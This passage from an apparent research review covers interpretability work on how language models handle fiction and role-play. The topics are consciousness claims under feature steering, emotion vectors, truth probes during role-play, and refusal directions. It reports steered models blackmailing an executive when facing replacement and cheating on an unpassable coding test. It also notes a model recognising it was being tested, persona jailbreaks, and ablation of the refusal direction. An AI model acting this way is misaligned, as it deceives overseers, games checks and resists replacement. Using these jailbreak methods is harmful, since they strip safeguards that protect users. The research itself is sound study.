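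This is evidence against the label, although DeLeeuw and colleagues call their results preliminary. It is also ambiguous, because bluffing is a legitimate move in a party game, and a network that tracked frames might handle "I am a Snail" differently from a lie told to a customer. A feature could represent sincere deception and still have no effect on a bluff.

The pooled test drew deception features and role-play features from one set, so its 96% and 16% can't show how much of the effect came from role-play. The single-feature curves help, since the feature for actively role-playing a character moved the answers in the same direction as the deception features. But role-play suspends the rules of assertion that lying breaks. If both kinds of feature have the same effect on one question, they may share some component that has little to do with lying or role-play, such as talk about what an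 AI is or a tendency to contradict.

Some deception features may reflect a tendency to contradict. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) lists the ten features that appeared most often when its researchers traced how a model produces deceptive text. Eight have labels related to secrecy, such as "Hide / hidden", but the other two are "Negation" and "Negation and inability". Lowering a negation feature would make a model less likely to write "I am not conscious" without changing its honesty. However, the two negation features fed into none of the other eight, while "Obscuring information" and "Secrets / confidentiality" each connected to six of the ten, so negation seems peripheral in that network. None of the labels that Berg and colleagues name mentions negation.

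### Trained denials

Lowering the features might simply weaken the model's trained disclaimers about feelings. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) tested 115 models and found such denials across the industry. Its count is broad, since it includes "the question is genuinely uncertain" as well as flat statements that an AI has no preferences. *Claude and performative uncertainty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the self-referential prompt itself happened to bypass the disclaimer.

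Berg and colleagues offer two replies. If lowering the features relaxed a general filter on everything that training discourages, the model should also have produced violent, toxic or sexual text, but ratings for such text stayed at the bottom of the scale. Raising the features made the text more toxic, when a stronger filter should have made it less so. These results count against the idea that steering acts on a general filter, but a model could have a narrow habit of disclaiming feelings that is separate from its other refusals.

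Their other reply is that lowering the features produced no claims at all in the control conditions. Those zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because lowering the features could make claims more likely there and still produce none in 20 trials. In log-odds, which Bigelow and colleagues used to measure steering, 96% is about 3.2 and 16% is about −1.7, so the difference between lowered and raised features is 4.8. If lowering the features accounts for half of this, or 2.4, and the unsteered log-odds of a claim after a control prompt are −7 (an invented figure), then lowering the features would bring them to −4.6, a rate of 1%. At that rate, 20 trials would contain no claims about four times out of five.

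In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) tested eight small chat models, of up to 9 billion parameters, with and without the chat template, the fixed formatting that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. On questions about themselves, the models disclaimed inner experience or ability in 53% of replies with the template and 36% without it. Claims such as "I feel" rose from 1% with the template to 15% without it. The weights were the same in both cases, so a good part of what these models say about their feelings depends on formatting.

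In three of the models, he then built a disclaimer direction from the usual difference of averages and steered with it at a middle layer.

| Share of replies with a disclaimer | Unsteered | Direction added | Direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 70% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 75% | 90% | 65% |

A random direction of the same length had little effect on Llama and Gemma but lowered Qwen's rate by 25 points, more than subtracting the disclaimer direction did. The drop in Qwen's rate is therefore not reliable evidence of the disclaimer direction's effect. At 1.5 times the strength, subtracting the disclaimer direction cut the pooled rate to 5%, but 15% of the replies were incoherent.

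When Maczan lowered the disclaimer direction, the model's claims of feeling mostly did not change. Disclaimers and claims of feeling also had separate directions, with cosine similarities between 0.17 and 0.44. So removing denials is not enough to make a model claim feelings. This fits Berg's results fairly well. On this reading, the self-referential prompt supplies the language of experience, and lowering the features removes the disclaimer that would otherwise cut it off. A question about Roman history doesn't prompt such language, so lowering the features there does not lead the model to claim feelings.

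This combined explanation is untested. Maczan's models are much smaller than Llama 3.3 70B, and nobody has compared his direction with the features that Berg and colleagues used. Computing the cosine similarity between them in one model would be an easy first check. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that ablating the refusal direction in open models amplified their reports of their own internal states. It warns that people could use the method to produce "more convincing but unfaithful self-reports". If refusal training does suppress such reports, Berg and colleagues' case against a filter is weaker. They concede that they cannot rule out a partial weakening of training, and that only work with base models would settle the question.

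### A lean towards "yes"

Every claim of consciousness from Llama was a "yes" answer, so anything that made the model more agreeable would have looked like a rise in claims. Steering is known to make models more agreeable. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic researchers added a vector for a concept such as oceans to a model's hidden states and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 said yes and named the concept in about 20% of trials. *Introspection or entropy?* repeated the procedure on open models and found that the injection also raised the score of the word "YES" on unrelated questions.

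Two of Berg's results count against the simplest version of this explanation, a general lean towards "yes". A lean large enough to reach 96% should probably have shown up in the control conditions. It should also have made the model agree with more misconceptions on TruthfulQA, where lowering the features gave the more truthful answers. Neither result rules out a lean that appears only when the model is already about equally likely to answer "yes" or "no".

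Asking the question in reverse would be a more direct test. If Llama with its role-play features lowered answered "yes" to both "Are you conscious?" and "Do you lack consciousness?", the explanation would be agreeableness. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, paired questions such as "Is it true that you are conscious?" with their negations, but without steering. The models denied sentience, and truth probes gave no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful. This counts against the suggestion that denials are the performance. However, the models answered direct yes-or-no questions without first going through a long self-referential exercise, and Kaiser and Enderby say that the two methods address different questions and could usefully be combined.

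Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the steering result by October 2026, and attempting one has become harder because Goodfire retired its demo and API in February 2026. DeLeeuw and colleagues worked partly with a downloaded copy of the autoencoder for the 70B model, but its features had no labels, so a new team would need to match or relabel them before it could turn down the role-play features again.

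The effect remains real and large after these criticisms, but its meaning is unclear. The experiment is evidence against the simple theory that a role-play feature makes Llama claim to be conscious and that lowering this feature stops the claims. It is much weaker evidence that the remaining claims are sincere. Of the rival explanations, a weakened habit of disclaiming has the most independent evidence.

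### Emotion directions taken from stories

The other study left claims of consciousness aside and steered emotions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, worked at Anthropic on the company's own Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "desperate", and had the model write paragraph-long stories in which a character feels each one, with twelve stories on each of 100 topics. For every emotion *e* they computed

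*v_e = (mean state over stories about e) − (mean over the stories for all emotions)*

starting from the 50th token of each story, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They also removed the main directions of variation found in emotionally neutral transcripts, because topics and formatting had sometimes affected the readings.

The directions come entirely from fiction about characters. Sofroniew and colleagues then added them while the model was acting as an AI assistant. The steering strengths below are fractions of the typical length of a hidden state.

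One test measured the model's preferences by having it choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, which gave each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Adding the "blissful" vector over the words for an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, those that were active on well-liked activities also tended to raise scores when added (r = 0.85).

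The larger effects were on misconduct. In one scenario, an AI called Alex learns from company emails that it faces replacement and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In a coding test, the model has to pass a speed check that no legitimate solution can pass, but it can cheat by exploiting a pattern in the test cases.

| Share of runs, steering strength 0.05 | Unsteered | Towards "desperate" | Away from "desperate" | Towards "calm" | Away from "calm" |
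|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmails the executive | 22% | 72% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Cheats on the coding test | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Over seven coding tasks of this type, cheating rose from about 5% with "desperate" at −0.1 to about 70% at +0.1. Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail rarer, so the effects did not simply follow how pleasant the emotion was. Adding "angry" made blackmail more common at low strength but less common at high strength, where the model exposed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage.

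In the coding transcripts, steering affected the model's conduct as well as its style. Steering toward "desperate" made the model cheat more often, with no clear sign of emotion in its writing. Steering away from "calm" also produced cheating, but with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Since the model cheated both with and without the dramatic style, the style did not cause the cheating in this case.

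The blackmail result is harder to interpret because Alex is a named character in an invented company, so the model was already in a role of sorts. Sofroniew and colleagues also had to use an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final version was so often aware of being tested that it never blackmailed anyone. Recognising that a scene is staged is close to recognising a frame, and it apparently changed the model's behaviour a lot. The coding test has no character or plot, so it is better evidence that directions from fiction affect the Assistant itself.

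### Whose emotion a direction encodes

The "afraid" vector should be active when a frightened girl speaks in a story. To see whether the Assistant has emotion vectors of its own, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a human and an AI, setting each speaker's emotion independently. They then computed separate vectors for each speaker's emotion during the AI's turns and during the human's turns.

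The vectors grouped by whether the emotion belonged to the current speaker. The AI's fear on the AI's turn had nearly the same direction as the human's fear on the human's turn. The fear of whoever was *not* speaking had a different, almost perpendicular direction, which was also shared between human and AI. Renaming the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2" made little difference, and neither did presenting the dialogue as a story told by the Assistant. The vectors from the original stories were closer to those for the current speaker.

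Claude therefore seems to represent a speaker's emotion in much the same way whether the speaker is the Assistant, a user or a character. Sofroniew and colleagues found no significant representations specific to the Assistant, though they may have missed some. They regard the emotion vectors as machinery for modelling characters that the model inherited from pre-training, and they take no position on whether the model feels anything.

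The vectors also follow the emotion relevant to the phrase being written, rather than a speaker's lasting mood. When a text mentions a calm friend and later refers to the friend as "her", the friend's emotion reappears at "her", so the model retrieves it when it is needed. The researchers also looked for a lasting mood by training a classifier on dialogues in which a speaker's emotion was hidden or irrelevant. In one setting, where the speaker was writing a story, the classifier identified the speaker's own emotion 76% of the time, against 7% by chance. On ordinary documents, though, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, and the researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. A reliable classifier would separate what a writer feels from what the writer's characters feel. The study does report a direction for "deflected"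 emotion, as when someone stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally make them angry, which shows that the model can represent a difference between expressed and felt emotion.

If the model uses the same "afraid" direction for the girl in the cave and for the Assistant, that direction cannot mark speech as non-literal, because its activation would be about the same on "I am frightened" in the story and in the chat. Any such mark must be in another direction or in information that the model retrieves from earlier in the text.

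The way the vectors are built would also hide such a mark. Suppose that the average hidden state over frightened stories is a sum of three parts: a general part *m*, a part *f* present in all fiction, and a part *a* for fear. Let *ā* be the average of the emotion parts. Subtracting the average over all the stories gives

*(m + f + a) − (m + f + ā) = a − ā*

and the fiction part has vanished. The same subtraction on ordinary dialogues, where *f* is absent, also gives *a − ā*. So finding the same vectors in stories and chats is no evidence that the model lacks a mark of fiction. It does suggest that fear itself is encoded similarly on both sides of the frame, because a special kind of fictional fear would have survived the subtraction.

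### Crossing an emotion with a frame

No published experiment appears to have steered an emotion direction and a frame direction independently in the same model. Doing so would separate what a sentence expresses from whether the speaker is committed to it. The experimenter would add the "afraid" vector or leave it out, and set a candidate frame direction to its average in either stories or sincere chat, while the model writes a few first-person sentences. After switching off the steering, the experimenter would ask the model who was frightened, then give it an unrelated task on which fear should affect its choices. If the frame direction carries a mark, the results should look roughly like this:

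| Steering while the model writes | Fear in the sentences | Whose fear, when asked later | Later choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Afraid" added, frame set to sincere chat | High | The speaker's own | More fearful |
| "Afraid" added, frame set to stories | High | A character's | Almost unchanged |
| "Afraid" left out, either frame | Low | Nobody's | Unchanged |

In log-odds, the probability of a fearful choice on the later task can be written as

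*log-odds = β₀ + β₁E + β₂F + β₃EF*

where *E* is 1 if the experimenter added the "afraid" vector, and *F* is 1 if the frame direction was at its story level. A working mark predicts a positive *β₁*, because fear carries over in sincere speech, and a negative *β₃* of similar size, because the story frame contains it. For the amount of fear in the sentences themselves, *β₃* should be close to zero. If the frame direction merely made the writing duller, fear would fall in the sentences as well.

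When Danilov and colleagues repeated their work on Llama 3.1 8B, they found one candidate for the frame direction, a layer 15 feature that was active in every sample of role-play and story and in no sample of ordinary Assistant speech. It was also active in 85% of samples from a control in which the model continued a text, so it may respond to writing in any voice other than the Assistant's. The feature belongs to the Immersive Simulation Mode group, which can also respond to a user's strong emotion, so it may overlap with the emotion vectors. Subtracting the frame direction's component along the emotion direction can remove this overlap. Claude's hidden states are not public, so an outside team would have to build emotion vectors in an open model. This looks feasible because Sofroniew and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found similar emotion directions in other models.

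The design would also need to hold the disclaimer direction constant. Otherwise the Assistant might deny being afraid out of habit, and the denial would look like a sign that it was treating the fear as fiction. The role-play features from Berg's experiment could then replace the frame direction. If they mark framed speech, raising them should keep the fear in the text but attribute it to a character. If raising them instead replaces the fear with a statement that the speaker is only a program, the features control disclaimers.

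## Whether what the model represents as true moves with the story or role

When children pretend, their beliefs don't change. If a language model handles fiction and role-play the same way, what it represents as true should not change while it plays Darwin or writes about dragons. Truth probes can test this, but two studies from 2026 seem to disagree. In one, playing a historical character hardly changed what the model represented as true, while in the other, truth readings reversed over the course of a conversation.

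Fiction makes a truth probe harder to interpret, because a sentence can be true in a story and false of the world. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) separates agreement with world knowledge from agreement with a context, which may be fictional. "Peter Pan can fly" agrees with its story but not with world knowledge. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) treats truth in fiction as a separate type, alongside empirical, logical and other types of truth. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) counts statements about fictional things as neither true nor false. A probe trained on ordinary facts will still give "Peter Pan can fly" a score, but we can't tell from the score whether the hidden state reflects world knowledge or the story. Claims that are plainly false of the real world but that a character would assert are easier to test.

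### Fifteen characters from the past

Sturgeon and colleagues did this with ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character they had Claude write 120 statements of several kinds. "Era-believed" statements, such as the claim that the aether transmits light waves, are false today, but the character would probably have accepted them. "Era-false" statements are on the same topics, but the character would have rejected them. Both kinds are false, so a difference between them can't come from their truth.

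They gave Llama 3.3 70B each character in four ways:

- A system prompt described the character's identity, era, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge.
- Up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, in the first person and without the character's name, preceded the test.
- Fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers in character.
- Character training, the most thorough method, taught the model to prefer answers that fit a written account of the character's worldview, then trained it on the character's descriptions of itself.

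The prompted model identified itself as the character every time, and the fine-tuned model did so 98.4% of the time. With 32 examples, the rate was 50.4% and varied greatly with the character's fame.

For comparison, the researchers used emergent misalignment, in which narrow training produces broad bad behaviour. After training on bad medical advice, Llama gave misaligned answers to 6% of unrelated open-ended questions.

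The "lift" is how much an intervention raises the truth probe's score for a set of falsehoods, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones 1. Two further tests measured Llama's behaviour. In the first, the researchers put a false claim into the conversation as the model's own answer, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the second, they asked a question whose answer depends on the claim. A judge model decided whether Llama defended the claim in the first test and whether it reasoned from the claim in the second.

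| Llama 3.3 70B | Lift of false claims | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a character | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The +0.28 comes from statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, while the first two rows concern era-believed claims. The 56% covers 13 categories of statement, including simple geography, where the lift was about 0.01. The misaligned models defended false claims in every category, which Sturgeon and colleagues interpret as general rigidity. The paper also describes the +0.124 inconsistently, as a lift in one place and as a difference between era-believed and era-false statements in another.

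Even so, fine-tuning on a character barely moved the truth reading. Afterwards, era-believed claims averaged 0.43 on the scale and era-true claims 0.86. Fine-tuning raised the era-believed claims by only 0.05, so they must have averaged about 0.38 before it. The probe evidently scores false Victorian beliefs well above the average falsehood, perhaps because such claims are common in text.

The amount of training doesn't explain the contrast with emergent misalignment. With 7,049 training examples each, the model trained to be Ada Lovelace had a lift of +0.17 and the misaligned model had a lift of +0.44. With 4,000 each, the lifts were −0.03 and +0.18.

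If the model quarantined the role, its truth reading should stay stable, but a network that retrieves the same facts about the aether whoever is speaking would give the same result without a non-literal mark. The main test also placed each statement in the user's turn, so the probe measured a claim the model was given rather than one it made in character. The researchers rescored the statements in the model's own turn and found no significant change.

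An actor playing Darwin would defend the aether if an audience member objected, but the fine-tuned model usually backed down, often while still speaking as Darwin. It defended 64.9% of the era-true claims, 14.2% of the era-believed ones and 0.5% of the era-false ones. The role made some difference, but modern knowledge mattered much more. The pretence left the model's beliefs unchanged, but in Nichols and Stich's terms, the filter that should keep clashing beliefs out of the game worked badly.

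If a model marks role-play as non-literal, it should defend the aether in character and reject it out of character. The challenge "Are you sure?" doesn't distinguish these cases, because it could be addressed to Darwin or to the model playing him. Asking each question once in character and once after explicitly ending the role-play would separate them.

### Why the "protection gap" looks so much larger

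Sturgeon and colleagues also report that role-play "protects" era-believed falsehoods, with numbers that seem to contradict the small lift. At the same layer of Llama, the protection gap was +0.93 for fine-tuning, +0.86 for prompting, +0.56 for character training and +0.46 for 32 examples. The gap is

*gap = (change in score of era-believed claims) − (change in score of era-false claims)*

A gap can therefore be large even when no falsehood has moved towards truth, if the era-false claims fall further than the era-believed ones. The results from an earlier layer show this pattern. The last row is the difference between the two rows above it.

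| Change in raw probe score, Llama layer 30 | System prompt | Fine-tuning | 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain truths | −2.38 | −2.55 | −3.26 |
| Era-true claims | −1.61 | −1.00 | −1.84 |
| Era-believed claims | −0.91 | −0.07 | −0.50 |
| Era-false claims | −1.88 | −1.67 | −1.38 |
| Protection gap | +0.97 | +1.60 | +0.88 |

Every category fell, and era-believed claims fell least. Under fine-tuning, era-believed claims hardly moved, so nearly all of the gap between them and the control came from the drop in the control.

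The units also differ, because the gaps are in the probe's raw scores and the lift is on a scale from 0 to 1. For character training, the paper gives the gap in both units with the original model's probe, and +0.56 in raw score corresponds to +0.04. At that rate, fine-tuning's gap of +0.93 would be about +0.07, the same order of magnitude as its lift. The gap is reliable, since it was positive for all 15 characters under prompting and fine-tuning, but it is a slight change in ranking among claims the model still places on the false side.

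In Llama, some of the gap doesn't depend on the character. The gap was +0.88 with the matching biography, +0.67 with biographical facts from the other characters, and +0.33 when neutral facts replaced the biography. In Qwen 3 8B, only the matching biography produced a positive gap.

Character training is the only method that may have changed what the model represents as true, and the size of the change depends heavily on the probe. On the 0-to-1 scale, its protection gap was +0.04 with the original probe, +0.20 with a probe retrained on the altered model, and +0.39 with the original direction and a fresh calibration. After character training, the truth direction had a cosine similarity of 0.40 with the original, compared with 0.82 after ordinary fine-tuning on a character. The character-trained models also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the base model did, which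 is consistent with the larger gaps and suggests that these models may no longer be pretending in any useful sense.

### Truth readings that flip during a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions, added each possible answer in turn, and read the hidden state on the word "Yes" or "No". They summarised the probe's scores *φ* as a margin, summed over the questions:

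*margin = Σ [φ(question, correct answer) − φ(question, wrong answer)]*

The margin is positive when the model's states place correct answers on the factual side and negative when they place incorrect answers there instead.

In their first test, the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day". After two example answers, the margin on ordinary science questions had turned negative. The probe had perhaps learned which answer the model was supposed to give rather than which was true, so the researchers retrained it on examples that included opposite-day conversations. It then had to find something that stayed the same when the expected answers were reversed.

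They then replayed two scripted conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other it praises the power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. After each conversation, the margin was negative for questions about its subject, even with the stricter probe, but stayed roughly the same for general science questions. Gemma's accuracy also fell from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions and from 86.4% to 36.4% on the consciousness questions, but it still answered 95% of general questions correctly. A live conversation with Gemma about consciousness had a similar effect to the script.

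Another script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious. The reading swung back and forth as the model spoke for each side, even though the transcript still contained everything said earlier. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign of role-play rather than a change in the model's underlying beliefs. This is a serious problem for the represented-truth sense of sincerity, because if the reading follows whoever is speaking, each side would count as sincere during its own turns.

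Openly framed fiction had a much weaker effect. The researchers had the model appear to write a science-fiction story on request, then asked questions about the story's subject. The readings barely changed after a story about a civilisation inside the sun. They changed more after a story about a language model with Gemma's own name that becomes conscious, but far less than in the conversations. This is the best evidence in either study that the frame matters, since similar subject matter had a weaker effect inside a story.

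However, there were only two stories, and they differ from the conversations in more than openness. The questions came after the story had ended, when the Assistant was presumably speaking again, but nothing had ended the role in the conversations. An extra exchange at the end of the chakra conversation suggests that this difference matters. The user said the model had been under evaluation and asked it to review its replies, and the scripted reply criticised them. The chakra margin then recovered much of the way.

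### Context moves truth readings without any role

Some of this movement would occur in any conversation, because truth probes respond to earlier sentences. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) gave models premises before a hypothesis and measured how probes rated it. In Llama 2 7B, one probe trained without premises gave hypotheses an average probability of 0.50 on their own, 0.78 after a premise that supported them and 0.24 after one that contradicted them. This is sensible, and readers of a story do the same when they infer that crossing a bridge is dangerous because a dragon guards it.

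But irrelevant premises also changed the probes' ratings. For probes trained without premises, an unrelated sentence or a string of random characters often changed the rating by about as much as the real premise did. A shift in a probe's truth rating during a story might therefore reflect the story's content or just the presence of extra text.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why a network would learn a truth direction that depends on the surrounding text. True statements tend to appear near other true ones, and false statements near other false ones. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were about twice as likely as chance would predict to both be marked as not having happened. A network that infers early whether a passage is reliable can predict the rest of it better.

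The researchers built a small model of this situation. Each passage makes two claims, and both are correct with probability *ρ* or both random otherwise. If there are very many possible claims, knowing which kind of passage it is saves

*H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)*

bits when predicting the second claim. The saving is a full bit when half of the passages are reliable and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, a small network trained on such passages first memorised the facts, then much later developed a direction separating true passages from false ones.

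Novels contain many statements that are false about the real world, so this kind of learning could produce something close to a mark of fiction. But the direction would not distinguish novels from propaganda or honestly mistaken writing, which also contain clusters of falsehoods. A study could test for this by placing the same plain fact in a novel, a hoax and an encyclopedia and comparing the truth readings.

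There is some evidence of such an effect. In Sturgeon and colleagues' data, the scores of plain truths fell at least as much as those of any other kind of statement under every role-play method in the table above. In Gemma, all answers, correct or not, shifted somewhat towards the non-factual side during the consciousness conversation. However, longer context could have caused both shifts, and the gap between correct and wrong answers to general questions remained.

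### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Sturgeon and colleagues | Lampinen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B |
| How the role begins | A stated character, biographical examples or training | A conversation in which the model drifts into a position |
| Probe training | Plain true and false statements, without chat formatting | Yes-or-no answers, some of them in opposite-day conversations |
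| State read | Last token of a complete statement | The word "Yes" or "No" |
| Claims tested | Outdated beliefs about the world | Claims about chakras or the speaker's consciousness |
| Measure | Average score of a set of falsehoods | Difference between the correct and wrong answers to a question |

Size is unlikely to explain the difference between the Gemma and Llama models, though the two families could differ for other reasons. The readings changed more in the 27B and 12B Gemma models than in the 4B one, so if size were decisive, the 70B Llama's readings should have changed the most. Lampinen and colleagues also tried Qwen3 14B, but it answered the consciousness questions at chance even without a conversation, so they could repeat only the opposite-day test, where its readings also flipped.

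The readings flipped with or without the extra opposite-day training, so that isn't the cause either. The choice of token could matter more. The state on "Yes" combines a question with a reply, and it may partly reflect whether this speaker would give that reply. The state on the last token of a complete sentence depends less on who is speaking, particularly when the sentence is in the user's turn.

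The subject of the questions is probably the largest difference. "Do you experience qualia?" is about whoever "you" refers to. If the conversation has established a speaker who has experiences, "yes" is correct for that speaker, and the flipped reading may only show that the model has kept track of who is talking. Whether the aether exists doesn't depend on who is talking. This explanation works less well for the chakra conversation, to the extent that its questions concerned chakras rather than the speaker. But Gemma's knowledge of that subject was weaker to begin with, since it got more than a fifth of those questions wrong in an empty conversation.

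Whether the role is stated openly may also matter. A model told to be Charles Darwin or asked for a science-fiction story has good reason to treat the exchange as a performance, but the conversations about consciousness and chakras were not presented as role-play or fiction. If the model keeps what it represents as true separate from speech it recognises as performance, those representations should stay stable in the first two cases and shift in the third, which is roughly what the studies found. This reading most favours the idea that models mark speech as non-literal. But the explanation based on subject matter predicts the same results, and the studies never varied subject matter and openness separately.

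A crossed experiment would separate them. One version would gradually lead a model to advocate for the aether over a long conversation, without any stated role, then measure the margin for aether questions. The other would hold the consciousness conversation inside an explicitly announced play. If announcing the role protects the factual record, the margin should move in the first conversation but not in the second.

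### What an intervention would add

The results above come mostly from reading hidden states. Sturgeon and colleagues found that a statement's probe score predicted whether a model fine-tuned on a character would defend it. The rate was roughly 7% for statements scoring one standard deviation below average and 27% for those scoring one above. This correlation is modest (r = 0.21), and it doesn't establish that what the probe reads affects whether the model defends a statement. Some claims may be more plausible than others, which could raise both their scores and how often the model defends them. The correlation fell to 0.15 when the researchers used how far training had moved each statement's score instead of the score itself.

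Lampinen and colleagues ran one steering experiment, with mixed results. They found a direction in the state just before the answer that predicted whether the model would say "Yes" to a general question, and pushed the state along it. Without any conversation, this made Gemma more likely to say yes, as intended. The push also worked as intended after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakra conversation it made Gemma more likely to say no to questions about chakras. They point out that the experiment doesn't test the readings that flipped, which come from a later token.

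A fiction direction could be just as unstable. Adding it to an ordinary chat might turn "The bridge is closed" into a line of dialogue, while adding it in the tenth turn of a role-play might do nothing or even bring back the Assistant. An experimenter who tested only short prompts would miss this. Given the consciousness result, one successful long conversation would not prove that a direction is stable either.

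There is some evidence outside role-play that truth directions have causal effects. Schouten and colleagues moved Llama 2 13B's states over supporting premises towards "false", which lowered the probability that the probe assigned to the conclusions by up to about ten points. Ravfogel and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B was about 4.5 times less likely to give the right answer in a factual sentence after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the truth direction tended to raise the right answer's probability again, even after the false sentences.

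The same method could be applied to a model playing Darwin that has just affirmed the aether. If the probe's truth score for that claim reflects something that affects the model's answers, raising the score by a natural amount, such as the distance between an average falsehood and an average truth, should make the model defend the claim more often. Lowering it in a character-trained model should make that model back down. If neither changes the answers, the correlation between truth scores and defence is a by-product of something else. The changes have to stay small, because a large one can alter answers through an unnatural route, as in the puzzle experiments of *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*.

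These tests would show whether a truth reading matters within a role. Testing whether a mark protects that reading requires a direction for the frame itself. No research paper appears to have built a direction from fiction and sincere assertion, added or ablated it, and measured whether the output switched between the two, though unpublished attempts may exist. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) comes closest. It gave GPT-2 Small the openings of fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories and steered the continuations towards a different genre. Words typical of the new genre became more frequent, but the text was a story before and after steering, and the count of genre words would also rise if the vector only favoured those words.

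A model might represent a character's beliefs separately from what it represents as true, and so not need a separate signal for fiction. Schouten and colleagues describe work by Zhu and colleagues in which probes recovered, from short third-person stories, both what was true in the story and what the main character believed. Steering along those directions improved the models' answers to questions about the characters' beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues found that a probe could separate era-believed from era-false claims with 95.2% accuracy, along a direction almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine similarity −0.003). Llama can therefore represent that a Victorian would have accepted the aether without representing the aether as real. This direction doesn't mark speech as non-literal either, because it describes the claim and would presumably give the same reading in a history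 lecture as in role-play.

An experimenter could test a frame direction and a truth probe together in the chakra conversation. They would set the frame direction to its average level in openly told stories while the model processes the scripted replies, then stop steering and measure the margin. If the direction marks speech as framed, and that mark protects the factual record, the chakra answers should return to their original sides. In the science-fiction story, lowering the same direction should make the story's claims look true. If the margin doesn't move in either case, the frame and the truth reading are probably separate, and the weak effect of the stories needs another explanation. The experiment could also use the Darwin statements, which Sturgeon and colleagues have released with their code.

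## How fictional and role-play framing changes refusal

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. Persona prompts worked as jailbreaks, meaning they got past this refusal, in most of Lu and colleagues' tests. If models mark speech as non-literal, that mark could explain why these prompts work, because a model might not treat a request as dangerous when it is part of a game.

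### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is *discounting*, in which the model treats the request as less harmful because the setting is not real. Another is *disconnection*, in which the model still represents the request as harmful but no longer refuses as a result. The model may also speak as a *compliant persona*, a character who would agree to requests the Assistant would refuse. Each explanation makes a different prediction about what happens inside the model.

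| Explanation | Reading of harm | Refusal signal | What should bring refusal back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting | Lower inside the frame | Lower, because the harm seems smaller | Raising the reading of harm |
| Disconnection | Same inside and outside the frame | Lower | Raising the refusal signal |
| Compliant persona | Same inside and outside the frame | Never forms, or forms but doesn't reach the answer | Moving the model back towards the Assistant |

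Discounting depends most on a non-literal mark, since the model has to represent the setting as unreal before it can discount anything. It also requires the model to wrongly infer from the mark that the content is harmless. A model can reasonably write a villain's threat to burn down a house, because the threat puts nobody in danger. But working instructions for arson are just as useful to a reader in a villain's dialogue as in a manual. A model that tracked the fictional frame sentence by sentence would write the threat and still refuse the instructions.

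Harm could become disconnected from refusal without the model marking speech in any way. A compliant persona requires some record of who is speaking, but that record need not mark the speech as non-literal, because a character can be as sincere as the Assistant. Both explanations could also be true, since a change of persona might be the reason that harm stops leading to refusal.

### The refusal direction

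Most work on this question builds on a finding by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on harmful and harmless instructions and took the difference between the average activations for the two sets. In each model they found one direction that affected refusal. Removing it sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the physical health benefits of yoga and called yoga potentially harmful.

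An answer counted as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and a second model judged whether the answer was unsafe. Models are also trained to use some of these phrases as disclaimers, so a change in the refusal count can partly reflect a change in how often a model mentions being an AI.

The refusal direction occurs in more than one kind of network. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) studied models that use quite different mechanisms to pass information between tokens. They fitted a map from one model's hidden states to another's, used it to transfer the refusal direction, and removed that direction in the second model. This weakened refusal about as much as removing the second model's own direction, while removing a random direction had much less effect.

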